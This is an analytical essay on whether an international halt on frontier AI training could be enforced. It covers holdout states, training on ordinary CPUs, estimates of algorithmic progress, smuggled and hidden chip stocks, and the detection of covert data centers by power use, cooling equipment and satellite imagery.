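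Many countries could afford to run a program of the present size. At $20,000 each, 580,000 H100-equivalents cost about $12 billion, and OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At its peak, the Apollo program took 0.8% of American GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year today, according to Berg and Ho. The same share of a $2 trillion to $4 trillion economy, roughly the range of Russia and India, would be $16 billion to $32 billion a year. That could support something like OpenAI's 2025 program, but buying the chips for the 10²⁹ run would take at least 18 years of that spending. No holdout could match the whole industry's spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

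### Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates

None of the three holdouts that the LessWrong commenter named has a factory that can make advanced AI chips, so each would depend on the chips it had imported before the treaty took effect and any it could smuggle in afterwards.

In January 2025 the US government drew up a rule, later rescinded, that limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips each between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The cap was strict by industry standards, but 50,000 H100s working together could complete Grok 4's training in less than ten months, so a country that stayed within it could still have copied a frontier model from 2025. The same chips would take about 160 years to perform 10²⁹ operations. Ten times as many would take 16 years, and many of them would fail before the end.

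A large purchase before the treaty would therefore help mainly with catching up, and it would be hard to make quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia expects to sell at least $1 trillion of its current and next-generation chips through 2027 and still be unable to meet demand. A government that expected a treaty would have to outbid American technology companies or persuade the US government to give its order priority.

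The three countries lack different things. The Emirates could pay for the hardware and supply the power but would have to bring in most of the researchers. India has many engineers but would have to find the chips. Russia trains strong mathematicians, as the critic in the LessWrong exchange pointed out. But the United States already bars it from buying advanced chips, so it would probably start with the smallest stock of them.

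All of them would also lose something by staying out. MIRI's agreement would give only members access to the coalition's supervised chips, for approved uses. MIRI expects this to attract the countries that matter most, because those with many advanced chips usually depend on trade with the United States, China or both. The offer seems likely to attract India and the Emirates. Russia has put up with years of sanctions and is harder to persuade, but it would have little hardware to work with.

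### Ordinary servers instead of AI chips

A state without AI chips could try to train on the general-purpose processors (CPUs) in tens of thousands of ordinary servers, as the LessWrong critic suggested for Russia. Inspectors might ignore these processors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a treaty to classify certain chips as AI chips and exempt the rest, as American export controls do now.

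The difficulty is that ordinary servers are slow. As a rough assumption, suppose one performs 4 trillion useful operations per second, a hundredth of an H100's speed. Older servers are slower, and some recent processors have circuits for AI arithmetic that could make them several times faster. At the assumed speed, repeating GPT-4's training in 100 days would take 600,000 servers, and repeating Grok 4's would take 14.5 million. Few states could afford 14.5 million servers, and none could hide them, because at 500 watts each they would draw about 7 gigawatts, nearly 40 times what the H100s need.

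With 50,000 servers, about what the critic had in mind, training GPT-4 would take a little over three years and training Grok 4 nearly 80. Servers ten times as fast would cut Grok 4's training time to eight years. These estimates exclude the time lost exchanging data between machines in different places, which could be considerable.

Better software might narrow the gap. *Compute Governance*, an Alignment Forum post about commodity hardware, describes a method called SLIDE that skips most of a network's calculations and performs only those likely to matter. In one test, SLIDE on a 44-core CPU trained a model 3.5 times faster than the usual method did on an Nvidia V100 AI chip, and later work raised the advantage to as much as seven times. But the test involved sorting Amazon products into hundreds of thousands of categories, a task in which nearly all the calculations for any one example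 are unnecessary. That is close to the best case for a CPU, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, which do much denser arithmetic.

So ordinary servers are a poor way to reach today's frontier, but they look more useful for breaking a treaty with a low limit. On the same assumptions, 50,000 of them could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two months. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as many operations, in under eight months. If better algorithms ever allowed a model as capable as Grok 4 to be trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-R1, those servers could train it in the same time.

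## How fast the required compute falls

To train a model as capable as Grok 4 with as little compute as DeepSeek-R1, developers would have to cut the requirement by a factor of 125. Depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right, this could take anywhere from 14 months to 18 years. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, and researchers usually count better training data as part of it. If progress is steady, then

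compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *a*ᵗ

where *a* is the yearly gain. A yearly gain of 3 leaves a third of the original requirement after one year and a ninth after two.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the required compute falls by a factor of about 3 each year. The paper studied 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It used an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data, and assumed that better methods made both more effective by a constant percentage each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption,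 the true growth rate of efficiency could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

A newer estimate of 6 a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to score 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same training recipe, so the differences between them show how much capability extra compute buys. Any further improvement in the leading models over time counts as algorithmic progress. The score rose by 0.297 a year for reasons other than compute, and each unit of compute (on a natural logarithmic scale) was worth 0.168, so

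*a* = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used to set the value of compute. The two older families give gains of 5 and 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate is for matching capabilities that already exist. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher tracked the least compute with which models from 2023 to 2025 had reached each of a series of benchmark scores. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold in a weighted average. Considering other evidence as well, Scher expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

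Some of the individual results are hard to believe. At one score, the required compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score with an enormous amount of compute about a week before an Anthropic model reached it with far less. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and a large Llama model were responsible for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold a year. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and use more compute when they answer. Even so, the commenter forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year.

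Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a much lower figure for learning algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that they have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. This excludes better data, the adoption of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), and one later correction to how developers scale it. He says he is no expert on training language models. One of his checks is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold gain from software and data over seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

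The table applies these rates to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP it took to train Grok 4 in 2025. The last column assumes a year of training on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly gain | Time for the requirement to halve | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 years | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 5.7 | 7.1 |
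| 6 | 4.6 months | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 3 months | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The times could be shorter, because Grok 4 probably used more compute than its capability required even in 2025. Scher and colleagues point out that the coalition would have to keep lowering its limit on unmonitored clusters to keep the same protection. If the required compute fell by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single chip in two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers. If it fell by a factor of 1.3 each year, that drop would take more than ten years.

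### Copying a result and going beyond it

A follower can cut the compute needed for an old result faster than a leader can cut the compute needed for a new one, because the follower can study the leader's methods and distill existing models. Distillation sometimes saves a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the original's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute.

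A holdout state that is behind when the leaders halt would therefore benefit from the high rates only until it caught up, after which the lower rates would apply. The government of the United States or China could secretly keep a copy of the best existing model, so a covert program there might not need to catch up, and only the frontier rate would apply.

Ho and colleagues calculate that if training compute had stayed constant, better methods alone would have raised the leading score by about 0.3 a year. The actual rise was 0.55. Freezing the size of training runs would therefore slow progress by a factor of only about 1.8, which isn't enough for a long delay unless dangerous AI is still many years away. Their range for the 0.3 estimate is 0.1 to 0.5, which implies a slowdown factor between 1.1 and 5.5. The calculation also assumes that methods would have improved just as quickly without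 larger training runs.

### How much depends on large training runs

That assumption may be wrong. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year while researchers were measuring these gains. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs, so the effect of growing compute can be mistaken for a steady stream of new ideas.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives the early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

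Gundlach and colleagues also studied the correction that Byrnes leaves out of his figure. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they trained on, and corrected this in 2022. The correction made little difference in small runs but cut the compute needed almost fourfold at the 2023 scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a developer whose runs grew with the industry's, methods improved about 3,360-fold over that period. For one whose runs stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could have been as little as 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

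A covert program with a fixed stock of hidden chips would be closer to the second developer. It would already have the Transformer and couldn't get more out of it by training on a larger scale. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses earlier figures from the same research, holding training compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP reduces the yearly gain from about 3.3 to 1.9. Most of the remaining gain comes from adopting the Transformer, which the covert program couldn't repeat.

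The evidence for this is thin, however. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and leading models have many thousands of times more. Gundlach and colleagues say that their totals are sensitive to how the LSTM scales, and they didn't test the training that teaches models to reason. Larger training runs also can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI observes that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

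Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that data has been the main source of improvement, though he sees signs that new algorithms have begun to matter more. Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages. They now pay experts to write material, generate more of it with other models, and choose carefully what to include. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared data and model designs from 2019 with those of 2025. They write that, on a naive interpretation of their results, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

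If so, more progress would continue even if training runs stopped growing. A hidden program could carry good data on a few hard drives and keep improving that data, although it would struggle to hire thousands of outside experts secretly. Some data methods may help small programs most. Forethought cites research suggesting that filtering data improves models trained with little compute but doesn't help, or even does harm, when compute is plentiful.

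Limited compute also makes new methods harder to find. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Others may look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run, so a program without enough compute for one would never discover their value.

A shortage of chips didn't stop DeepSeek from improving its methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made to satisfy export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 31 million hours on H100s. But the improvements that helped DeepSeek most work best in large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such compute-dependent improvements from those that help at any scale. DeepSeek also still had thousands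 of chips and could read other laboratories' research.

A yearly efficiency gain of 1.3 to 3 times seems a reasonable assumption for a violator working beyond the point where the leaders stopped, with a fixed stock of chips and little outside help. The lower figure fits Byrnes' estimate and the small-scale results from Gundlach and colleagues. The higher figure allows for better data and for reasoning methods that the experiments left out. Below that point, a yearly gain of 10 times or more is plausible while there are still stronger models to copy. A holdout with a growing supply of chips could exceed either rate.

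### The chance of a method that needs few chips

All these estimates assume that AI will keep developing roughly as it has. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. It would not get its capabilities from training data, and if built efficiently, it would need very little compute to learn to do everything people can. His low estimate of past progress fits this view because he expects a new design rather than a long series of improvements to the present one. He thinks researchers who find a workable approach soon get close to the best it can do, so the new kind of AI could go from promising to dangerous very quickly.

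Scher and colleagues include this possibility in their case for restricting research, and they also worry about large jumps within the present approach. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the Transformer with a sevenfold reduction in required compute, equal to nearly two years of average progress, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the reduction is much larger at today's scale. The coalition would have time to lower its limits if required compute fell steadily by a factor of three each year, but it might not have time if the fall came in a sudden jump.

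There are reasons to doubt that such a method is close. A researcher writing for Epoch AI thinks large savings at fixed compute are probably hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them already. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter thought a small laboratory was unlikely to reach superintelligence without massive computing power, since about 90% of past algorithmic progress had depended on scale. But that record comes almost entirely from work on neural networks that benefit from more compute, so it is weak evidence about an approach that few people have tried. Experiments with such an approach would also need little enough compute for a small team to run many of them.

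It is therefore better to treat a radically more efficient method as a yearly risk than to include it in the average gain. If the chance of someone finding one were 2% a year, it would reach 18% over a decade. At 5% a year, it would reach 40%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones. A treaty could raise or lower the risk. It would remove most of the money and legal freedom for AI research, but it would also give anyone determined to continue a strong reason to look for methods that need few chips.

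### Banning, hiding or publishing research

MIRI would address this risk by banning the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow and inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs the agreement permits use only approved methods. A new technique in one of those runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

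Small experiments would be much harder to catch. Gundlach and colleagues could already measure the Transformer's advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which takes a single H100 about 25 seconds. Sixteen H100s could run for 18 days before reaching 10²² FLOP, the point at which MIRI's agreement requires approval. Below that threshold, enforcement would depend mainly on someone revealing the work. That might be enough to catch a company with hundreds of employees, but it would probably fail against a few people who trusted each other, or against a government protecting its own researchers.

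Forethought argues that if progress depends on scale, a cap on training would prevent much of it, making a research ban less necessary. This seems right for improvements that show their value only in large runs. But a cap doesn't help against a method that works on a handful of chips. A research ban would be the main protection against such methods, and this is also where it would be hardest to enforce. MIRI's ban could still slow the search for them considerably by taking away salaries, conferences and open collaboration.

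A commenter in the *AI 2040* discussion proposed secrecy as a less drastic option. Researchers would need security clearances, and sharing important results without permission would be a serious crime. Chinese and American observers would work in each other's laboratories. The commenter cited longstanding US controls on military radar and nuclear weapons research. Open publication has helped later entrants in AI. Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

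But this arrangement would give both governments every important discovery. Another participant asked what would happen if the laboratories found an extremely efficient route to superintelligence. Each government could then use it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other was. The commenter accepted that this would probably end in disaster, but defended secrecy as a way to delay the discovery and keep it from spreading further. Such secrecy might keep ideas from a poor holdout or a private group, but it would do little to stop the two states with the most chips and the best researchers from cheating.

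Plan A instead makes research public. One of the plan's authors argued in the discussion that restrictions on speech would make it harder for people to judge whether AI was safe. But if someone published a discovery that cut the required compute tenfold, every hidden chip would immediately be as useful as ten were before.

Forethought doubts that Plan A could limit this danger by slowing algorithmic progress while training runs grow. The largest runs under the plan would increase from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, making methods that save more compute at larger scale increasingly obvious. For example, Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Researchers following the plan's rules could discover such a method, and would then have to publish it.

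Another participant in the discussion suggested that governments reverse the plan's priorities by restricting the chip supply and letting research continue, and thought this alone could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That estimate is more believable if progress depends on scale, since a chip shortage would then slow research as well as training.

### When AI does the research

AI systems could speed up research into better methods, including a violator's. Because gains compound, doubling the pace of research would turn a yearly gain of 3 into 9, and tripling the pace would make it 27. The 16 H100s in the table would then be enough to train a model like Grok 4 after about three and a half years at double the pace, or a little over two at triple the pace, instead of seven.

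Some researchers think the acceleration could sustain itself, with AI improving the methods that produce better AI. In the usual model, progress keeps getting faster if doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles training efficiency, and the effect fades if the gain is less than a doubling. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, but Epoch AI points out that they ignore how much past progress came from larger training runs. The researcher who reviewed the estimates for Epoch now thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold gain within a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow such an acceleration without stopping it.

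These forecasts mostly concern leading companies, which could use hundreds of thousands of chips for research. A covert program would have to divide a much smaller stock among running its AI researchers, testing their ideas and training new models. AI could help write code and choose experiments, but the program still couldn't run experiments that needed more compute than it had. It would gain most from AI researchers if small experiments were enough to find better methods, as Byrnes expects for the kind of AI he thinks will replace language models.

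A halt would also leave existing AI systems in use. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers had already trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research, the coalition would have to supervise how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would require more intrusive inspections. Plan A would deliberately create such models and keep them in guarded facilities. A covert program that stole one could do research without recruiting many scientists, so fewer people could expose it.

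## How many chips could be kept out of sight

A covert program might need fewer staff if it used stolen AI models, but it would still need chips that inspectors don't know about. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and perhaps a million of them had no known owner. By 2029 there could be 200 million, and the AI Futures Project's estimates imply that China could hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

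### Produced minus traced

Inspectors can estimate the most that anyone could be hiding before they find a single chip. They take the number of chips produced and subtract those they can trace to an owner:

possibly hidden = produced − traced

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how many chips investigators couldn't trace, using figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI computing power. Of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million belonged to large companies that the database names, 1.12 million had gone to Chinese customers, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten didn't trace any chips themselves, but they expect that investigators could trace much of this last group too, leaving "on the order of a million" chips, or about 5% of the total.

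These units are called chips, but the numbers only make sense as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different. A million H100-equivalents could be about 435,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, or more than three million of Nvidia's older A100s.

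A treaty would also need a list of chips and their addresses, and estimates of who owns the chips are far from that. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers began with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. They divided that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, and checked the result against what Microsoft and Meta had spent on equipment and buildings. They did not trace individual chips to buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's chips, although it had searched only for large facilities.

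The remainder is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If the production estimate were 5% too low, the true remainder would be two million instead of one. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a wider spread than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. The data also begin in 2022 and leave out unsold inventory and the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

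The remainder also isn't a true upper limit if an owner helps hide chips. A Chinese cloud company could tell inspectors that it had scrapped 20,000 chips and then give the chips to a government laboratory. The remainder wouldn't include those chips, because they would have a known owner. To rule this out, inspectors would have to see the chips or their remains.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The missing 50,000 are mostly recent models and have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for none having gone there. Still, the chips missing from this one company would be enough to supply a serious covert program.

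### What China could divert

The AI Futures Project gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, though the United States might still have suspicions. The estimate assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently, and that the United States carried out Plan A's tracing policies well.

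The number of chips this represents depends on when the deal starts. The table shows the number for the stock at the end of 2025 and for the 200 million H100-equivalents in the project's scenario at the start of 2029.

| Share of world compute | At the end of 2025 | At the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end) | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.25% (used in the scenario) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.75% (median) | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
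| 1.4% (high end) | 280,000 | 2.8 million |

The project's median estimate for a covert program is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the program later. The scenario follows a covert program with about 500,000. One of the plan's authors defends the long delay by comparing that amount with the compute available to everyone else. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, 200 times as much as the covert program has. With the median amount, the ratio would be about 67. The 1.5% of chips that Astral Codex Ten describes as hidden is at the top of the project's range, so it is closer to a bad case than to the expected one.

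The team admits that its members had different intuitions about covert programs and that it remains substantially uncertain. The high end of its range is 14 times the low end. The team is also estimating how well its own plan would work, and it assumes the United States does its part competently.

### What smugglers have already moved

Chip smuggling to China provides some evidence of how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

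The researchers began by adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a group accused of diverting servers made by the American company Supermicro. The researchers then allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light. They had no direct evidence for that fraction and chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. With these adjustments, they estimated that about 530,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted in all.

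Epoch AI also estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the amount each one sold, which gave about 700,000 chips. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers, some offering a few dozen chips and others handling orders of 2,000. The result is close to Epoch AI's other estimate, which is some reassurance, but both have very wide ranges. Estimates from ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are also similar. However, ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

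Trade records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this route alone would account for a good part of the total.

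Much smaller purchases happen too. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without the proper credentials sold them the chips as part of much larger contracts. A covert program would need about 1,800 times as many to reach 100,000 chips, so it would probably depend on a few large diversions, which are easier to trace.

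The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock, which is more than twice the high end of the AI Futures Project's range. Excluding the chips in known allegations still leaves nearly 2%. This suggests that the range is too low unless governments become much better at tracing chips.

There are reasons to expect that hiding chips under a treaty would be harder than smuggling them into China has been. The smugglers had several years and faced fairly weak enforcement, whereas a treaty would bring mandatory declarations, inspections and monitoring by two governments' intelligence services. Chips hidden from Washington also aren't necessarily hidden from Beijing. Chinese companies use many of them for ordinary business, and a Chinese government that meant to comply could make the owners declare them. But a government that meant to cheat could use its own intelligence services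 to hide chips, while the smugglers were mostly private dealers.

China could also divert chips from its own factories, where outsiders know much less about production. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If Huawei made the larger number and inspectors couldn't rule out the smaller one, China could hide the equivalent of 98,000 B300s without contradicting the inspectors' records. To detect this, inspectors would need the factories' production data and a way to check it.

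### How notice and registration change the total

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. The number of physical chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers switched to faster models. Nvidia's total sales of computing power also nearly tripled that year, so the smuggled share seems to have stayed fairly constant.

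At the 2025 rate, each month adds 40,000 H100-equivalents. The 120-day deadline in MIRI's draft treaty would leave time for about 160,000 more. A year of public negotiations would allow 480,000, about as many as the covert program has in the AI Futures Project's scenario. These figures assume a constant rate, but a government expecting a treaty would have a strong reason to increase it. Anthropic similarly warned in 2025 that a delay in limiting other countries' chip imports under export controls would give China "a window to smuggle chips via third countries". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wanted tighter controls, but the concern is reasonable.

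Secret negotiations would give anyone who might hide chips less warning, though probably not much less. A deal this large would involve chipmakers, cloud companies and many officials on both sides, and the two governments that could hide the most chips would know about it from the start.

Registering chips before negotiations begin would help more. About nine-tenths of the computing power in the 2029 scenario would come from chips made after 2025. If factories recorded each new chip and governments tracked it to a data center, inspectors would start with good records for most of the stock. If a million H100-equivalents from before 2026 stayed hidden and every later chip was accounted for, 0.5% of the computing power in 2029 would be hidden, all of it in chips at least three years old.

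A register of new chips also gives cheaters little warning, because it can begin at the factory on the day a government announces it. If owners are asked to declare the chips they already have, they can move some elsewhere before the deadline. Chips could also report their own location by signing messages with a secret key. This would spare inspectors many visits, but someone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

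Once inspectors control all new production, the hidden stock can't grow. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would then need to search only for chips that were already missing when the treaty began. More chips could go missing the longer governments wait to start a treaty. Scher and colleagues give the spread of hardware as one reason to reach an agreement soon.

### What a hidden stock could do

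A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days if it were used for nothing else. A program with no customers could give about a quarter of its chips to its main training run, based on Dean's forecast of how a leading company divides its chips.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Grok 4's training, all chips | Grok 4's training, a quarter of the chips | 10²⁹ operations, all chips |
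|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 19 months | 79 years |
| 500,000 | 29 days | 4 months | 16 years |
| 1.5 million | 10 days | 6 weeks | 5 years |

These estimates therefore suggest that a covert program could hide more than enough chips to reproduce a 2025 model. ChinaTalk estimates that China's AI industry needs only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and research. Most of the industry's other chips serve customers, which a covert program would not have.

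But it would still need chips to run its own models, both for reinforcement learning and for any AI researchers it used. A critic of Plan A fears that this limit could disappear, because a human brain may perform only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100's rated speed. If AI became that efficient, 1.5 million hidden chips could do as much thinking as well over a million people. Reaching that efficiency would take a breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects, and nobody has shown that current methods can come close to it.

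Hidden chips would also fall behind newer ones. Past generations of chips stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress. An old chip can still do as much arithmetic as when it was new, so its age matters mainly if other people have better ones. Under Plan A, other people would have better chips, and 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.05% of the world's compute in 2029. Under MIRI's halt, nobody else could train large models, so the same hidden chips might support the most powerful training program in the world.

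Chip failures set a firmer limit, because a program without suppliers can't replace the chips it loses. The total work it can ever do is the number of chips multiplied by their average working life. A run of 10²⁹ operations takes about 8 million chip-years. If chips last five years on average, 500,000 of them provide 2.5 million chip-years, too few to finish the run, and they would still fall short if they lasted ten. Even 1.5 million chips lasting five years would provide only 7.5 million chip-years. The true lifetime is uncertain, and a program could extend it by keeping some chips in storage or taking parts from broken machines.

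Better algorithms can offset chip failures by reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a secret project has 500,000 chips that last five years on average, can spend one year on its largest run, and wants a capability that takes 10²⁹ operations today. If its algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year, it could start that run after about ten years if no chips failed, but only after more than forty with failures. If they become three times as efficient each year, failures would delay the start only from about two and a half years to three.

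## How a covert program would be found

Hidden chips attract little attention in storage, but a covert program needs electricity, cooling and staff to train models with them. Satellites can usually spot an undisguised data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in about five months.

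### Buildings, cooling and power

From above, a data center can look like a warehouse except for its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, and removing that heat takes large chillers or rows of cooling towers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and such equipment would look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Sites with 1,000 chips or fewer can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

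The table shows how the signs fade as sites get smaller. It uses Dean's estimate of 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Easy to confuse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Smelters, cryptocurrency mines, other large data centers |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |
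| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 130 kW | Ordinary air conditioners | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

The threshold of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Recognizing the large data centers also doesn't rule out false alarms. If the software scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

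Satellites can photograph buildings without anyone's permission, but only from the outside. Aircraft take sharper pictures but have the same limit, and a state can close its airspace to them. Inspectors can read electricity records only if the power company cooperates, and a government running a covert program could prevent that.

A steady demand of 130 megawatts is about 2% of New York City's average consumption. A power company would notice a customer that large, but it might not know what the customer was doing, because some cryptocurrency mines use as much. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, and some reach 500. A site that generates its own power also wouldn't appear in electricity records. A program with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need nearly 2 gigawatts, about as much as OpenAI's whole fleet used at the end of 2025.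 It would be very hard to overlook if it were all in one place.

Newer chips make a given amount of computing power harder to detect because they use less electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center in Nebraska uses 237 megawatts for 199,000 H100-equivalents, not counting cooling. By late 2028, Epoch AI expects the same site to hold 904,000 H100-equivalents and use 395 megawatts. At that efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 44 megawatts plus cooling. A program that hid its chips in 2025 and couldn't get new ones would not benefit from these efficiency gains.

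Studies of known data centers give some idea of what satellite images can show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem close to complete until August. The images also made the promised opening in the third quarter of 2025 look unrealistic, and the company later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

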